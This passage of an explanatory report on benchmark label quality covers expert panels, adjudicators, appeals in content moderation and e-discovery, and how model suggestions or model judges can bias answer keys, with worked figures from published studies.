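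A dominant member can cancel the benefit of having a panel. If one of three experts always follows a senior colleague, their two votes always win, and the panel is right only as often as the senior colleague, which is 85% of the time in the earlier example. A facilitator can reduce this risk by asking junior members to speak first and by having everyone vote again in private after the discussion. Members should be free to keep their original answers, because requiring everyone to agree before the meeting ends favors the most stubborn member.

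### Who breaks ties

Another common design uses two experts and calls in a third only when they disagree. With the same 85% accuracy and independent mistakes, the first two are both right on 72.25% of items, both wrong on 2.25%, and split on 25.5%. If the third expert is equally good, the final answers are right 93.9% of the time, the same as with a full panel of three, but the third expert reads only about a quarter of the items. A third expert who is right 95% of the time raises the figure to 96.5%. The calculation assumes that the third expert doesn't know which colleague gave which answer, because their rank or reputation may otherwise influence the decision.

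A drawback of using an adjudicator is that one person may decide many of the items alone. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models help professionals such as notaries, auditors and physicians to break their own codes of ethics. It draws on 15 Russian-language codes and matches requests that conflict with a clause to legitimate requests set in the same situation. Three qualified specialists judged whether models' answers violated the relevant clause, and an adjudicator resolved what they left unsettled, which was about a quarter of the ratings on this question.

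The specialists' judgments included 660 answers to legitimate requests. The share that violated a clause depends on how one combines the same ratings:

| Rule for combining the ratings | Share of answers in violation |
| --- | --- |
| The adjudicator's label stands wherever there is one | 13.6% |
| The majority decides, and the adjudicator only breaks ties | 18.9% |
| Every individual rating counts separately | 21.3% |

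There are 90 violations under the first rule and 125 under the second. Because the adjudicator settles the ties under both rules, the difference must come from at least 35 answers on which the adjudicator overruled a majority of the specialists. The data can't show whether the adjudicator was right to do so. The adjudicator could have been right each time, since the retina study suggests that a careful senior reader can correct two hasty ones, but a different adjudicator might have produced a different rate.

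The choice of rule also affects how closely the benchmark's AI judge appears to match human reviewers. The judge found violations in 12.3% of the same answers, and Anichkov and colleagues report no statistically significant difference from the adjudicated 13.6%. Under the majority rule, the judge's figure would have been about a third lower than the human one.

The judge agreed with the adjudicated labels more closely than the specialists agreed with each other. Its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.915 on requests that conflicted with a code, while pairs of specialists scored between 0.73 and 0.84 across all the answers. An adjudicated label is less noisy than one person's rating, so the judge's higher score doesn't show that it is more accurate than a specialist. The specialists and the judge had also seen the same notes explaining how each task was meant to threaten the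 clause. When the researchers removed these notes from the judge's instructions, its agreement with the adjudicated labels fell to 0.872, so the shared notes may account for some of the original agreement. Anichkov and colleagues say that agreement between the panel and the judge does not establish that either is right.

A benchmark team that uses an adjudicator should limit the role to ties, or require a written reason for overruling a majority. It could also split the disputed items among several adjudicators and give some items to more than one, which would show how much the decisions depend on the adjudicator.

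### What to record

Medical studies often leave out the details that readers need to judge a panel. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 83% of studies omitted key information, and only 36% explained how the panel handled disagreements. A decade later, Kellerhuis and colleagues still couldn't tell in 21% of studies how the panel reached its decisions. They note that the standard reporting rules for diagnostic studies give little guidance on panels.

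*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with 20 reporting standards, developed with surveys of researchers who had used expert panels. The standards cover who the experts were, what training and instructions they received, whether they judged cases alone first, how well they agreed, and how they resolved disagreements. They also cover power imbalances within the panel and conflicts of interest, including whether panel members co-wrote the study. The guideline sets no minimum number of experts. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues checked 30 recent studies against it and found that the average study had failed to report on a third of the standards.

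A benchmark can publish the individual answers as well as a written description. For each item, the record should contain each panel member's first answer and reason, any later change, and the name or code of whoever broke a tie. Other researchers can then recompute the result under a different rule, as in the TenetBench table.

Panel members should also state how confident they are, because a two-to-one vote among confident experts is different from one in which all three are guessing. Only about 5% of the studies in the later review collected this information.

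Disputed items should stay in the results. Kellerhuis and colleagues found studies that excluded patients on whom the panel disagreed, and they strongly advise against this practice because it makes the diagnostic test look too accurate. Suppose a panel disagrees on a quarter of a benchmark's items, and a model matches the final label on 60% of those items and 95% of the rest. The model scores 86% overall, but dropping the disputed items would raise its score to 95%.

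### What carries over to law and ethics

The reasons for separate first answers, varied training and complete records apply to any panel, but medicine's main advantage is that a biopsy or the course of the illness can sometimes show whether the panel's diagnosis was right. Handels and colleagues gave their experts two years of follow-up information before asking for the final diagnosis. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on apps that suggest diagnoses, recommends a "delayed-type reference standard", in which clinicians review what happened to each patient after a set period. Such checks are uncommon even in medicine. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies and found that only 10 compared the panel's diagnosis with any other method, four of them using clinical follow-up.

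Legal experts can disagree widely even when they have formal grading standards. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on Germany's scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average. This gap is partly due to the number of graders, since a larger group is more likely to include extreme marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest marks from three graders would typically differ by just under three points, which is still a large difference on a scale where 4 is a pass.

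The voting arithmetic also assumes that each question has a right answer. Suppose 60% of qualified lawyers consider three weeks a "reasonable time" to report a defect, and 40% don't. A randomly chosen panel of three will vote "reasonable" 65% of the time, and two such panels will reach opposite answers 46% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. Larger panels will side with the 60% more consistently because they reflect the profession's opinion more accurately, but that doesn't make them better at judging the question.

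The team behind a legal or ethics benchmark can at least measure how much its labels depend on who was on the panel. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, split six experts into two panels of three and divided the patients between them, but assigned 20 patients to both panels to measure agreement. A benchmark team can do the same with a random sample of its disputed items. If the two panels often disagree, the team has little basis for treating either panel's answer as a correction of the original label.

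## Escalation and appeals in content moderation and legal document review

A panel decides only the items that reach it, so on a large benchmark someone has to choose which disputes go to a senior reviewer. Developers whose models lost points will also want a way to challenge the labels. Social media companies and litigation teams have run escalation and appeal procedures for years, on far more items than most benchmarks contain. Their records show how much the final labels can depend on who may appeal and what they gain by winning.

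### From first reviewer to outside appeal

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms, some showing uncovered nipples. Software removed the post for nudity, even though the platform's rules allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness.

A disputed post can pass through several stages. First, software or a human reviewer, often a contractor, compares it with the written rules. If the user objects, a second reviewer looks at it. That reviewer usually has the same rules and not much more time, so this stage is better at catching slips than misunderstandings that both reviewers share. Harder cases go to policy staff, who may know the local language or politics and can ask the people who wrote a rule what they meant it to cover.

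Alongside appeals, quality auditors recheck a sample of ordinary decisions, or they mix posts that senior staff have already labeled into a reviewer's queue and see whether the answers match. The second method depends on the senior staff's labels being correct. If they forgot the breast cancer exception to the nudity rule, a reviewer who remembered it would be marked wrong. Senior staff also find it easier to settle labels for clear cases, so audit scores probably overstate reviewers' accuracy on disputed ones.

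The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision, and platforms can't leave the review to software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board of outside experts that chooses a few cases to review. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations.

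After the Board took up the breast cancer case, the company restored the post without waiting for a ruling. In January 2021 the Board ruled that the removal had been wrong and recommended that the company regularly audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals. An audit could also find similar posts that were wrongly removed but whose owners never appealed.

### What an overturn rate measures

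Outside bodies often side with the user. In 2021 the Oversight Board received more than a million appeals, decided 20 cases, and overturned Meta's decision in 14 of them. Meta reviewed 130 cases that the Board was considering and concluded that it had made the wrong decision in 51. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified in Ireland, reported in September 2025 that it had decided about 1,500 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters. The overturned decisions include those the platform lost by default because it didn't supply the content for review.

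These rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes overall, because the cases are few and unusual. Users mostly appeal when they think they can win, and the Board looks for difficult cases with wide importance. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in a month, users appeal 2,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 800 posts. The overturn rate is 40%. Auditors then check 500 of the other 98,000 removals at random and find 10 mistakes, or 2%, which suggests about 1,960 mistakes among the removals nobody appealed. If the appeals were decided correctly, the error rate for all removals is about 2.8%.

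The overturn rate in this example is far higher than the true error rate, yet the platform found fewer than a third of its mistakes through appeals. Neither figure covers posts that the platform wrongly left up. The overturn rate can also change even if accuracy stays the same. If the platform makes appealing easier, more users with weak cases will appeal, and the rate will fall.

### When a hard case changes the rule

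Sometimes an appeal shows that reviewers applied a rule correctly but that the rule was bad. Meta used to remove posts that called anyone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word that is often translated as "martyr" but has several other meanings. In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end this blanket ban. Later that year, Meta agreed to remove such posts only if they also contained signals of violence or broke another rule.

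A post labeled "violating" in 2023 may therefore be labeled correctly under the old rule and incorrectly under the new one. Anyone who tests a model on such labels needs to know which version of the policy each label follows, just as they need to know the date of a legal label.

Waiting for appeals is a slow way to find unclear rules. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested whether disagreement among AI models can find them sooner. They worked with two education experts who were labeling what math tutors say to students, choosing among 29 teaching moves or "none". The experts had spent six months improving their codebook, the document that defines the labels. The researchers went back to an early version and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 statements. For each statement, they measured the models' disagreement as

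*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* / log₂ *n*

where *n* is the number of models, *p* is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. *D* is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. With six models, a three-to-three split gives 0.39, and an even split among three labels gives 0.61.

The researchers used these disagreements to get help from the experts in three ways. In one, the experts edited a model's draft revision of the codebook. In another, they answered questions a model had generated about unclear rules. In the third, each expert labeled 60 contested statements and explained each choice without seeing the models' answers. A model rewrote the codebook from those explanations. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other statements that the experts had labeled.

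| Codebook | Time per expert | Match with experts' labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | (starting point) | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labeled contested cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours, for the whole project | 57.8% |

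The model that worked alone was given the contested cases but didn't improve the codebook. He et al. suggest that it could only guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose. For a benchmark, this means models can help find gaps in a policy, but the people with authority over it still have to fill them.

The comparison with the experts' final version needs some caution because the experts had finished their six months of work before they tried the quicker methods. Someone new to the task might not do as well in three hours. Some test labels may also conflict with the final codebook, because the experts didn't revisit agreed labels when the codebook changed. A model that correctly applied a late rule could therefore be marked wrong if the label predated the rule. The study doesn't estimate how often this happened.

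It covers only one project, with two experts, and includes no legal or ethical questions. The method also can't find a rule that all the models misread in the same way, which is a common weakness of reviewing only disagreements.

### A senior lawyer with the final say

In US civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and lawyers may have to search millions of emails to find them. From 2006, the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested ways to do this search. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise in which eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The organizers invented a securities fraud lawsuit with seven requests for documents, called topics.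 The teams submitted 24 sets of results, called runs.

Each topic had one senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, who decided what counted as relevant. The teams had to reproduce that lawyer's judgment across the whole collection, and each team could consult the lawyer for up to ten hours per topic. This was prescriptive labeling, with one person setting the rules.

After the teams submitted their runs, the organizers drew a sample of documents for each topic. Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers labeled each document as relevant or not, using guidelines based mostly on the Topic Authority's answers to the teams. The teams then saw these first-pass labels and could appeal any they considered wrong by giving written reasons. The Topic Authority's ruling on each appeal was final, and labels that nobody appealed stood.

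Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, give the number of appeals and reversals for each topic. The last column shows the highest final score of any run, from the figures in Hedin and colleagues. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of a run's documents that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant documents that the run includes):

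F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Topic | First-pass labels | Appealed | Reversed | Reversed, share of appeals | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 201: prepaid commodity deals | 6,208 | 497 | 464 | 93% | 0.84 |
| 202: deals under an accounting standard | 7,205 | 708 | 584 | 82% | 0.76 |
| 203: financial forecasts | 5,427 | 283 | 255 | 90% | 0.77 |
| 204: destroying or keeping documents | 7,129 | 266 | 219 | 82% | 0.80 |
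| 205: energy schedules and bids | 5,920 | 967 | 932 | 96% | 0.61 |
| 206: contacts with financial analysts | 7,095 | 52 | 50 | 96% | 0.05 |
| 207: fantasy football and betting | 8,315 | 197 | 148 | 75% | 0.83 |
| All | 47,299 | 2,970 | 2,652 | 89% | |

Teams appealed about 6% of the labels and won 89% of the time. The Topic Authorities reversed 29% of the first-pass reviewers' "relevant" labels but only 2.6% of their "not relevant" ones. On Topic 201, one reviewer had marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. The reviewer had apparently looked for documents relevant to any of the seven topics, and the organizers threw out the batch.

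Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, describe the results before and after the appeals as dramatically different. Hedin and colleagues measured each run's improvement as a share of the improvement still possible, so a run that rose from 0.2 to 0.6 had gained half of the available 0.8. Runs whose teams appealed a larger share of their disagreements gained more, with a correlation of 0.86. On every topic except 206, the run with the highest final score came from the team that had appealed the largest share of its disagreements.

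On Topic 204, for example, a company called H5 and the first-pass reviewers agreed that 57 documents were relevant and disagreed about 240. H5 appealed 234 of the 240 and won 200. Another company, Applied Discovery, had 1,455 disagreements on the same topic and appealed none. H5 finished with an F1 of 0.80 and Applied Discovery with 0.12.

These figures don't show how much of the gap the appeals caused. A team that understood what the Topic Authority wanted would submit better results and know which appeals it could win. Hedin and colleagues raise this possibility, and H5 was one of the few teams to use more than half of its consultation time.

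### Who had reason to appeal

A team gained nothing by appealing a wrong label that matched its own answer. When several teams worked on a topic, a rival that had answered differently could appeal that label, so the competition exposed some errors that a review of a single model's disagreements would miss. But a successful appeal also changed the answer key for everyone. On Topic 205, a company called Equivio appealed 932 labels and won 925. Most of the appeals on that topic were requests for the Topic Authority to change "relevant" to "not relevant". Equivio had submitted far fewer emails than its two rivals, so its recall rose whenever a document it had left out stopped counting as relevant. Any rival that had submitted the document lost precision. One of the two rivals, Integreon, made no appeals, and the procedure gave it no second round in which to respond.

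Equivio's success rate suggests that its appeals were sound, but even sound appeals can distort the scores if nobody looks for errors in the other direction.

The incentives were most lopsided for emails that no team had submitted. Every team on the topic had a reason to appeal when a first-pass reviewer marked one of these relevant, because that lowered every team's recall, but no team had a reason to object when a reviewer wrongly marked one not relevant. For Topic 201, the organizers sampled 1,927 of the 562,971 emails that no team had submitted, so each sampled email represented about 290 emails. The final estimate was 1,524 relevant emails in the whole collection. One more "relevant" label among these sampled emails would have raised that estimate to about 1,800 and cut the recall of the leading run, submitted by the University of Waterloo, from 78% to about 65%.

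Before the appeals, the organizers told the teams each document's chance of selection and their own preliminary scores, so the teams could see which labels mattered most. On one topic in the previous year's exercise, appeals had overturned 51 of the 111 "relevant" labels on documents that no team had submitted. Many such labels are probably mistakes, since a reviewer who marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant will mislabel many documents in a large collection. But the appeals could correct only the mistakes that hurt the teams.

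On Topic 206, one of the two teams made no appeals and the other made very few. Of the labels appealed, 96% were reversed, but the organizers still considered the topic's final scores unreliable because many errors probably remained. Hedin and colleagues concluded that the process should depend less on participants' initiative. At the conference where the teams discussed the results, someone suggested rechecking the most heavily weighted "relevant" labels before releasing any scores.

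Access to the judge may have mattered too. In a joint account for the TREC Legal Track, the seven lawyers who served as Topic Authorities write that their idea of relevance became more precise as teams questioned them. Some teams' appeals relied on simple rules and missed refinements that the lawyers had given to other teams. The lawyers thought the quality of a team's questions mattered more than the time it spent consulting them. The correlation between consultation time and final F1 was 0.42, but with so few runs the data are also consistent with no relationship.

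A benchmark team can remove some of these advantages by sharing every clarification with all participants and hiding scores until appeals end. It can also appoint someone to appeal labels that no participant has a reason to challenge, including a random sample of labels everyone agrees on. Participants whose scores would fall if an appeal succeeded should have a chance to respond to it.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

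Grossman and Cormack examined whether the reversed labels were mostly mistakes or mostly judgments on which competent lawyers could differ. They took more than 600 documents whose first-pass labels the Topic Authority had reversed, up to 50 for each topic and direction of change. One of the two researchers read each document along with the request and the written guidelines, and classified it as clearly relevant, clearly not relevant, or arguable.

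| Topic Authority's ruling | Clearly right | Arguable | Clearly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed to relevant | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Changed to not relevant | 89% | 3% | 8% |

Grossman and Cormack concluded that human error caused the vast majority of the disagreements, although they had expected most of the documents to be arguable. A contract lawyer had marked an email containing the line "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as not relevant to the destruction of documents. One example they considered arguable was a question about where to store original guarantees, which isn't quite about keeping or destroying them. The Topic Authorities described many of the first-pass errors as flagrant.

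In the 2012 version of the study, Grossman and Cormack added a game to show that people can disagree even when there is a right answer. They asked eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, which of 25 letter T's were taller than they were wide. Every T's height differed from its width by more than 5%, so a ruler would have settled each one, but players weren't allowed to use one. Some pairs of players agreed on as few as 12% of the letters, and individual accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

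The researchers were not independent, as they acknowledge. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for Topic 204, and both later helped run the track. Cormack took part in the 2009 exercise with the University of Waterloo team, which won appeals on 1,336 documents, about half of all the reversals, so Cormack may have been judging rulings that favored that team. Neither article describes hiding the Topic Authority's ruling from the person rejudging the document, and the sample contained only documents that the Topic Authority had reversed. Grossman and Cormack published the documents and invited others to check their judgments.

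They also tested the consistency of one Topic Authority, Grossman. Cormack had found one clear error and nine arguable rulings among the sampled documents for Topic 204. Grossman judged these ten again without seeing any of the earlier labels. She repeated the original ruling on five, reversed it on three, and called two arguable. These were the most doubtful documents in the sample, so the result doesn't give an overall error rate, but it does show that a Topic Authority can rule differently on the same close case when judging it again.

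The study probably understates how many documents are arguable. Teams had to justify their appeals, so they had reason to choose clear errors. The study also covered only successful appeals, leaving out the roughly 320 documents on which the Topic Authority upheld the first-pass label, where close calls are likely to be more common. Grossman and Cormack estimate that only about 0.45% of all the labeled documents were arguable, but that figure counts only reversed labels. They say they have little reason to expect many more among the other documents.

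Their conclusion also depends on the kind of question. The requests covered any document that would "relate to" a subject, and one person had written guidelines on what that meant. A benchmark with a detailed policy and a recognized owner may get similar results. Careful rereading will resolve less disagreement over a question such as whether three weeks is a "reasonable time" to report a defect.

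### A dispute over human review

Results from the 2009 exercise became evidence in a wider argument about whether software can replace lawyers in document review. In predictive coding, a model trained on lawyers' decisions scores the remaining documents. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) used evidence from one large legal project to argue, in *Humans Against the Machines*, that adding human review to this process makes the results much more precise. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* that the main figures were wrong, and estimated the correct ones from other numbers in the article. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted a miscalculation and published fuller data in a response also titled *Humans Against the Machines*.

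| Figures | Precision, model alone | Precision with human review | Recall with human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original article | 80.7% | 96.4% | 72.3% |
| Grossman and Cormack's estimate | 80.7% | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| Keeling and colleagues' correction | 77.8% | 86.0% | 71.6% |

Recall for the model alone was 75% in all three versions. The corrected figures show a precision gain of about 8 percentage points, half of what the article had reported, and a 3.4-point loss of recall. Keeling and colleagues maintain that their conclusions still hold and point out that F1 rises from 0.764 to 0.782. Grossman and Cormack had objected that a single case study without confidence intervals couldn't establish that human review is superior, and the correction doesn't resolve that objection.

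The corrected figures come from a better check than the TREC appeals, because experts reviewed both acceptances and rejections whether or not anyone had complained. Subject experts reread a random sample of 1,602 documents that the model had selected, without seeing the first reviewers' decisions. They rejected 194 of the 1,384 documents that the reviewers had accepted, and accepted 57 of the 218 that the reviewers had rejected. If the original article had included the full table, readers could have found the error without having to infer the missing numbers.

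Keeling and colleagues also argue that the 2009 exercise can't show that software beats people, because human reviewers had helped the teams that used predictive coding. The appeals are another reason for caution, because the teams chose which labels to appeal and every successful appeal counted as a mistake by a first-pass reviewer. Scoring both the teams and those reviewers against the final labels therefore favors the teams. A study claiming that a model outperforms a benchmark's human labelers would likewise favor the model if the model's developer had filed the appeals.

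### Requiring a specific claim

When someone appeals a label without explaining what is wrong with it, the judge has to solve the whole problem again. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure in which the challenger must identify a specific error that someone else can check. In mathematics, this could be a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. An answer counts as correct if no challenge to it succeeds. They developed the procedure for problems so hard that people can't reliably write an answer key.

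One model writes a question and another answers it. The first model can accept the answer or challenge it by pointing out an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to verify. The second model can challenge the question as badly posed, for example by giving two readings that lead to different answers. The two models may then debate the claim for up to five turns each. Other models, which had no part in the exchange, vote on whether the claim is correct. A unanimous vote is final. If the vote is split, people judge only the disputed claim, and if they can't decide, the item is dropped.

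The researchers tested this with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The models challenged about a third of the answers they received. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of these challenges, unanimously rejected 10, and sent 44 to people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. When the researchers let a model make the final decisions, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed, even when that model was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022 that was the weakest of the eight at answering the questions. This supports the idea that checking a specific error is easier than solving the problem.

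An answer can survive a challenge and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues took answers that nobody had shown to be wrong and used another model to compare pairs that answered the same question. About 4% of the pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Unanimous judges can also share a mistake, and under these rules no person would see it unless the human reviewers also checked a random sample of unanimous votes.

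In this procedure, a failed challenge has the same result as accepting the answer, so the challenger loses nothing by trying. The researchers planned to reject any challenge that listed too many errors, but none did. A benchmark that takes appeals from companies would probably need a stronger deterrent, such as a limit on the number of appeals or a published record of failed ones.

Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and warn against extending it to areas where errors can't be checked in this way. They mention ethical reasoning and policy analysis as open questions. Parts of law seem to allow such checks. Someone challenging the answer "30 days" in the case against the Department of Veterans Affairs could cite the 60-day provision, and a judge could check the text without researching the whole question. A challenger could also show that an ethical item leaves out a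 fact that would change the answer, such as the age of the daughter whose messages her father read.

But nobody can point to a specific error in either the view that three weeks is a reasonable time or the view that it isn't. If a benchmark rejected every challenge that didn't identify a specific error, the original label would always stand in these disputes, simply because it came first.

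## Keeping the model from shaping its own answer key

A model can influence the labels that researchers later use to score it. Adjudicators may see the model's answer before forming their own, read its persuasive reasons, or know which of two answers is the model's. Sometimes the adjudicators are models themselves. In each case, the new label may match the model's answer for reasons unrelated to whether that answer is right, which raises the model's score. Checking agreed items as well as disputed ones doesn't remove this bias, because it affects the verdicts on both.

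### How suggestions change people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's answer first affected people's labeling, in a pre-registered experiment with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Workers chose which of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", fitted each excerpt. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1 and could ignore them.

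Majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when the suggestions were on screen. The researchers then scored both models against each set of human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Answer key | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels from unaided workers | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Labels from workers who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

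The models' answers were the same in both rows. Only the answer key had changed.

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not stop them from accepting most of them. In the group that saw them under the heading "Suggested tags from AI", majorities still chose more than 80%. The way suggestions were displayed had a larger effect on unanimity. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels. A team that treats agreement among labelers as a sign of quality would have preferred the second set.

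Other warning signs were missing too. Aided workers failed attention checks about as often as unaided ones, felt more confident, and were no faster. But their labels differed. Majorities of unaided workers applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while majorities of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19.

The suggestions may have improved some labels, since the task is subjective, unaided workers agreed only weakly to moderately, and the experiment had no independent standard. But the rise in F1 can't be evidence that the models were right, because people had partly copied the answer key from them. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test specialists, who may resist suggestions better. I would be cautious about relying on that resistance for disputed items, because specialists are often least sure about those.

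### Persuasive reasons and recognizable answers

Aharoni and colleagues had people compare ten pairs of answers, one written by an undergraduate and the other by GPT-4, to questions about whether and why an act was wrong. The raters judged GPT-4's answers more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, but they could also tell which answers were the model's. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes the preference to style. The undergraduates may also have given worse reasons, so the result doesn't show how a model would fare against an ethicist.

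The finding that raters recognized the model's answers is more troubling for a review panel. Removing the names from two answers doesn't hide their origin if one has the polish and structure of a chatbot's reply. Recognizing the model's answer can bias the verdict either way, since some adjudicators defer to AI and others distrust it.

Many benchmarks add a further imbalance because they store only a label, without reasons. If the panel sees "no" from the benchmark beside four paragraphs from the model, it sees arguments for only the model's answer. The earlier experiment with model-written reasons showed that models can produce arguments for nearly any label.

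### A blind review in two rounds

A team can guard against these influences by collecting fresh answers before it shows the panel anything else:

1. A coordinator who isn't on the panel gives each member the question, facts and policy that the model received. The batch mixes disputed items with a random sample of agreed ones.
2. Members answer alone and record a short reason and their confidence. The form then locks their answers.
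3. The coordinator shows two answers in an order drawn at random for each item. For a disputed item, these are the label and the model's answer. For an agreed item, they are the shared answer and a plausible alternative, so that members can't tell which items are in dispute.
4. Members see reasons for both answers, in the same format and at similar length, or for neither.
5. Members choose one answer, both, neither, or "can't tell". Anyone who departs from their first answer names the fact or source that changed their mind.
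6. At the end, members guess which answers came from the model.

The first round keeps the panel's judgments independent of the model, and the second lets members correct what they missed. A lawyer who overlooked the 60-day rule for appeals against a federal agency may learn of it only from the model's answer. The lawyer has to name the rule, so the coordinator can check that it exists and applies. The coordinator could not check a member's explanation that an argument "seemed stronger." The team should publish the results of both rounds so that readers can see how many labels moved toward the model's answer after the panel saw it.

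To match the reasons, an editor can reduce each one to a sentence and a citation, and write a reason for the label if the benchmark has none. If a model does the editing, a person should compare the results with the originals, because a model may strengthen a weak argument while tidying it. Withholding reasons is simpler and suits questions that members can research themselves. But members who research with an AI assistant may reintroduce a model's answer, so the rules should forbid such use or require members to record it.

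The guesses in the last step test whether the blinding worked. On 100 disputed items, a member who can't tell the answers apart will guess about 50 correctly, and the number will fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. If a member gets 75 right, the team should treat that member's second-round verdicts as unblinded. The first-round answers are still usable.

### When the adjudicators are models

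A model can favor another model's answers without seeing them, because models tend to make similar choices. Schroeder and colleagues also scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, and its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels. A team that let GPT-4 decide the labels would have raised Llama's score by 18 points, even though Llama had suggested none of them.

Legal examiners provide a more demanding comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to analyze a case in writing. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open-source model, had access to a searchable collection of legal texts.

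The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. Model graders' assessments of the written work often differed from those of the official examining committee. Karp and colleagues list incorrect citations and weak argument among the models' faults. A grader that doesn't look up citations can easily miss the incorrect ones.

The committee makes the final decision on who passes, even if it misjudges a point of law, so a model grader that reaches a different result has failed to predict the official one. Karp and colleagues also object that evaluators usually check whether model graders are right on average, while a legal ruling has to be right in the individual case. Newer models may grade better, but a team would need to compare them with a committee again before relying on them.

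### Relabeling that starts with models

Models are more useful for finding possible label errors. They can check every label cheaply, so people can focus on the doubtful ones. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum et al., 2024) used models this way and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was wrong in over two-thirds of cases.

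That is a good yield for a search but too low for automatic correction. If a third of the flags are false, replacing every flagged label will introduce one error for every two it removes, and each new error will match the models' answers. Nahum and colleagues also report that models may perform up to 15% better than when scored against the original labels. This figure is likely to overstate the models' performance, as is any score revised after a search that starts from disagreements.

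An audit of MedCalc-Bench shows that human checks can catch errors in labels a model helped produce. The benchmark asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from clinical notes. For the original labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts and scripts combined them. GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin in one case, and a script counted part of a coma score twice in another.

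In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate all 1,047 test answers. The model could search the web and run code but didn't see the old labels. It attempted each item five times, and the researchers generally kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. That left 887 items. On 220 of these, the new number differed from the old label by more than 5%, and on another 66 the model found that the notes didn't allow an answer. Together these make up 27% of the original 1,047 items.

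Three physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves, with one physician per item. In most cases, they saw only the notes and the question. They agreed with 37 of the recalculated labels (74%) and 10 of the original labels (20%).

This is strong evidence that the new labels are better where the two sets differ most. It doesn't mean that only 20% of the original labels were right, because the researchers chose the 50 items from those with the largest disagreements. It also doesn't show how often the old and new labels were both wrong. The physicians also co-wrote the paper, and each item had only one physician, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed.

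Even in this sample, the physicians rejected 13 of the 50 recalculated labels. Ye and colleagues checked the model's reasoning on the rejected items for systematic mistakes and corrected any they found in the items the physicians hadn't reviewed. They acknowledge that five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way. An earlier audit, which did show the model the old labels, had flagged a similar 26.6% of them. But that audit also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two results aren't independent.

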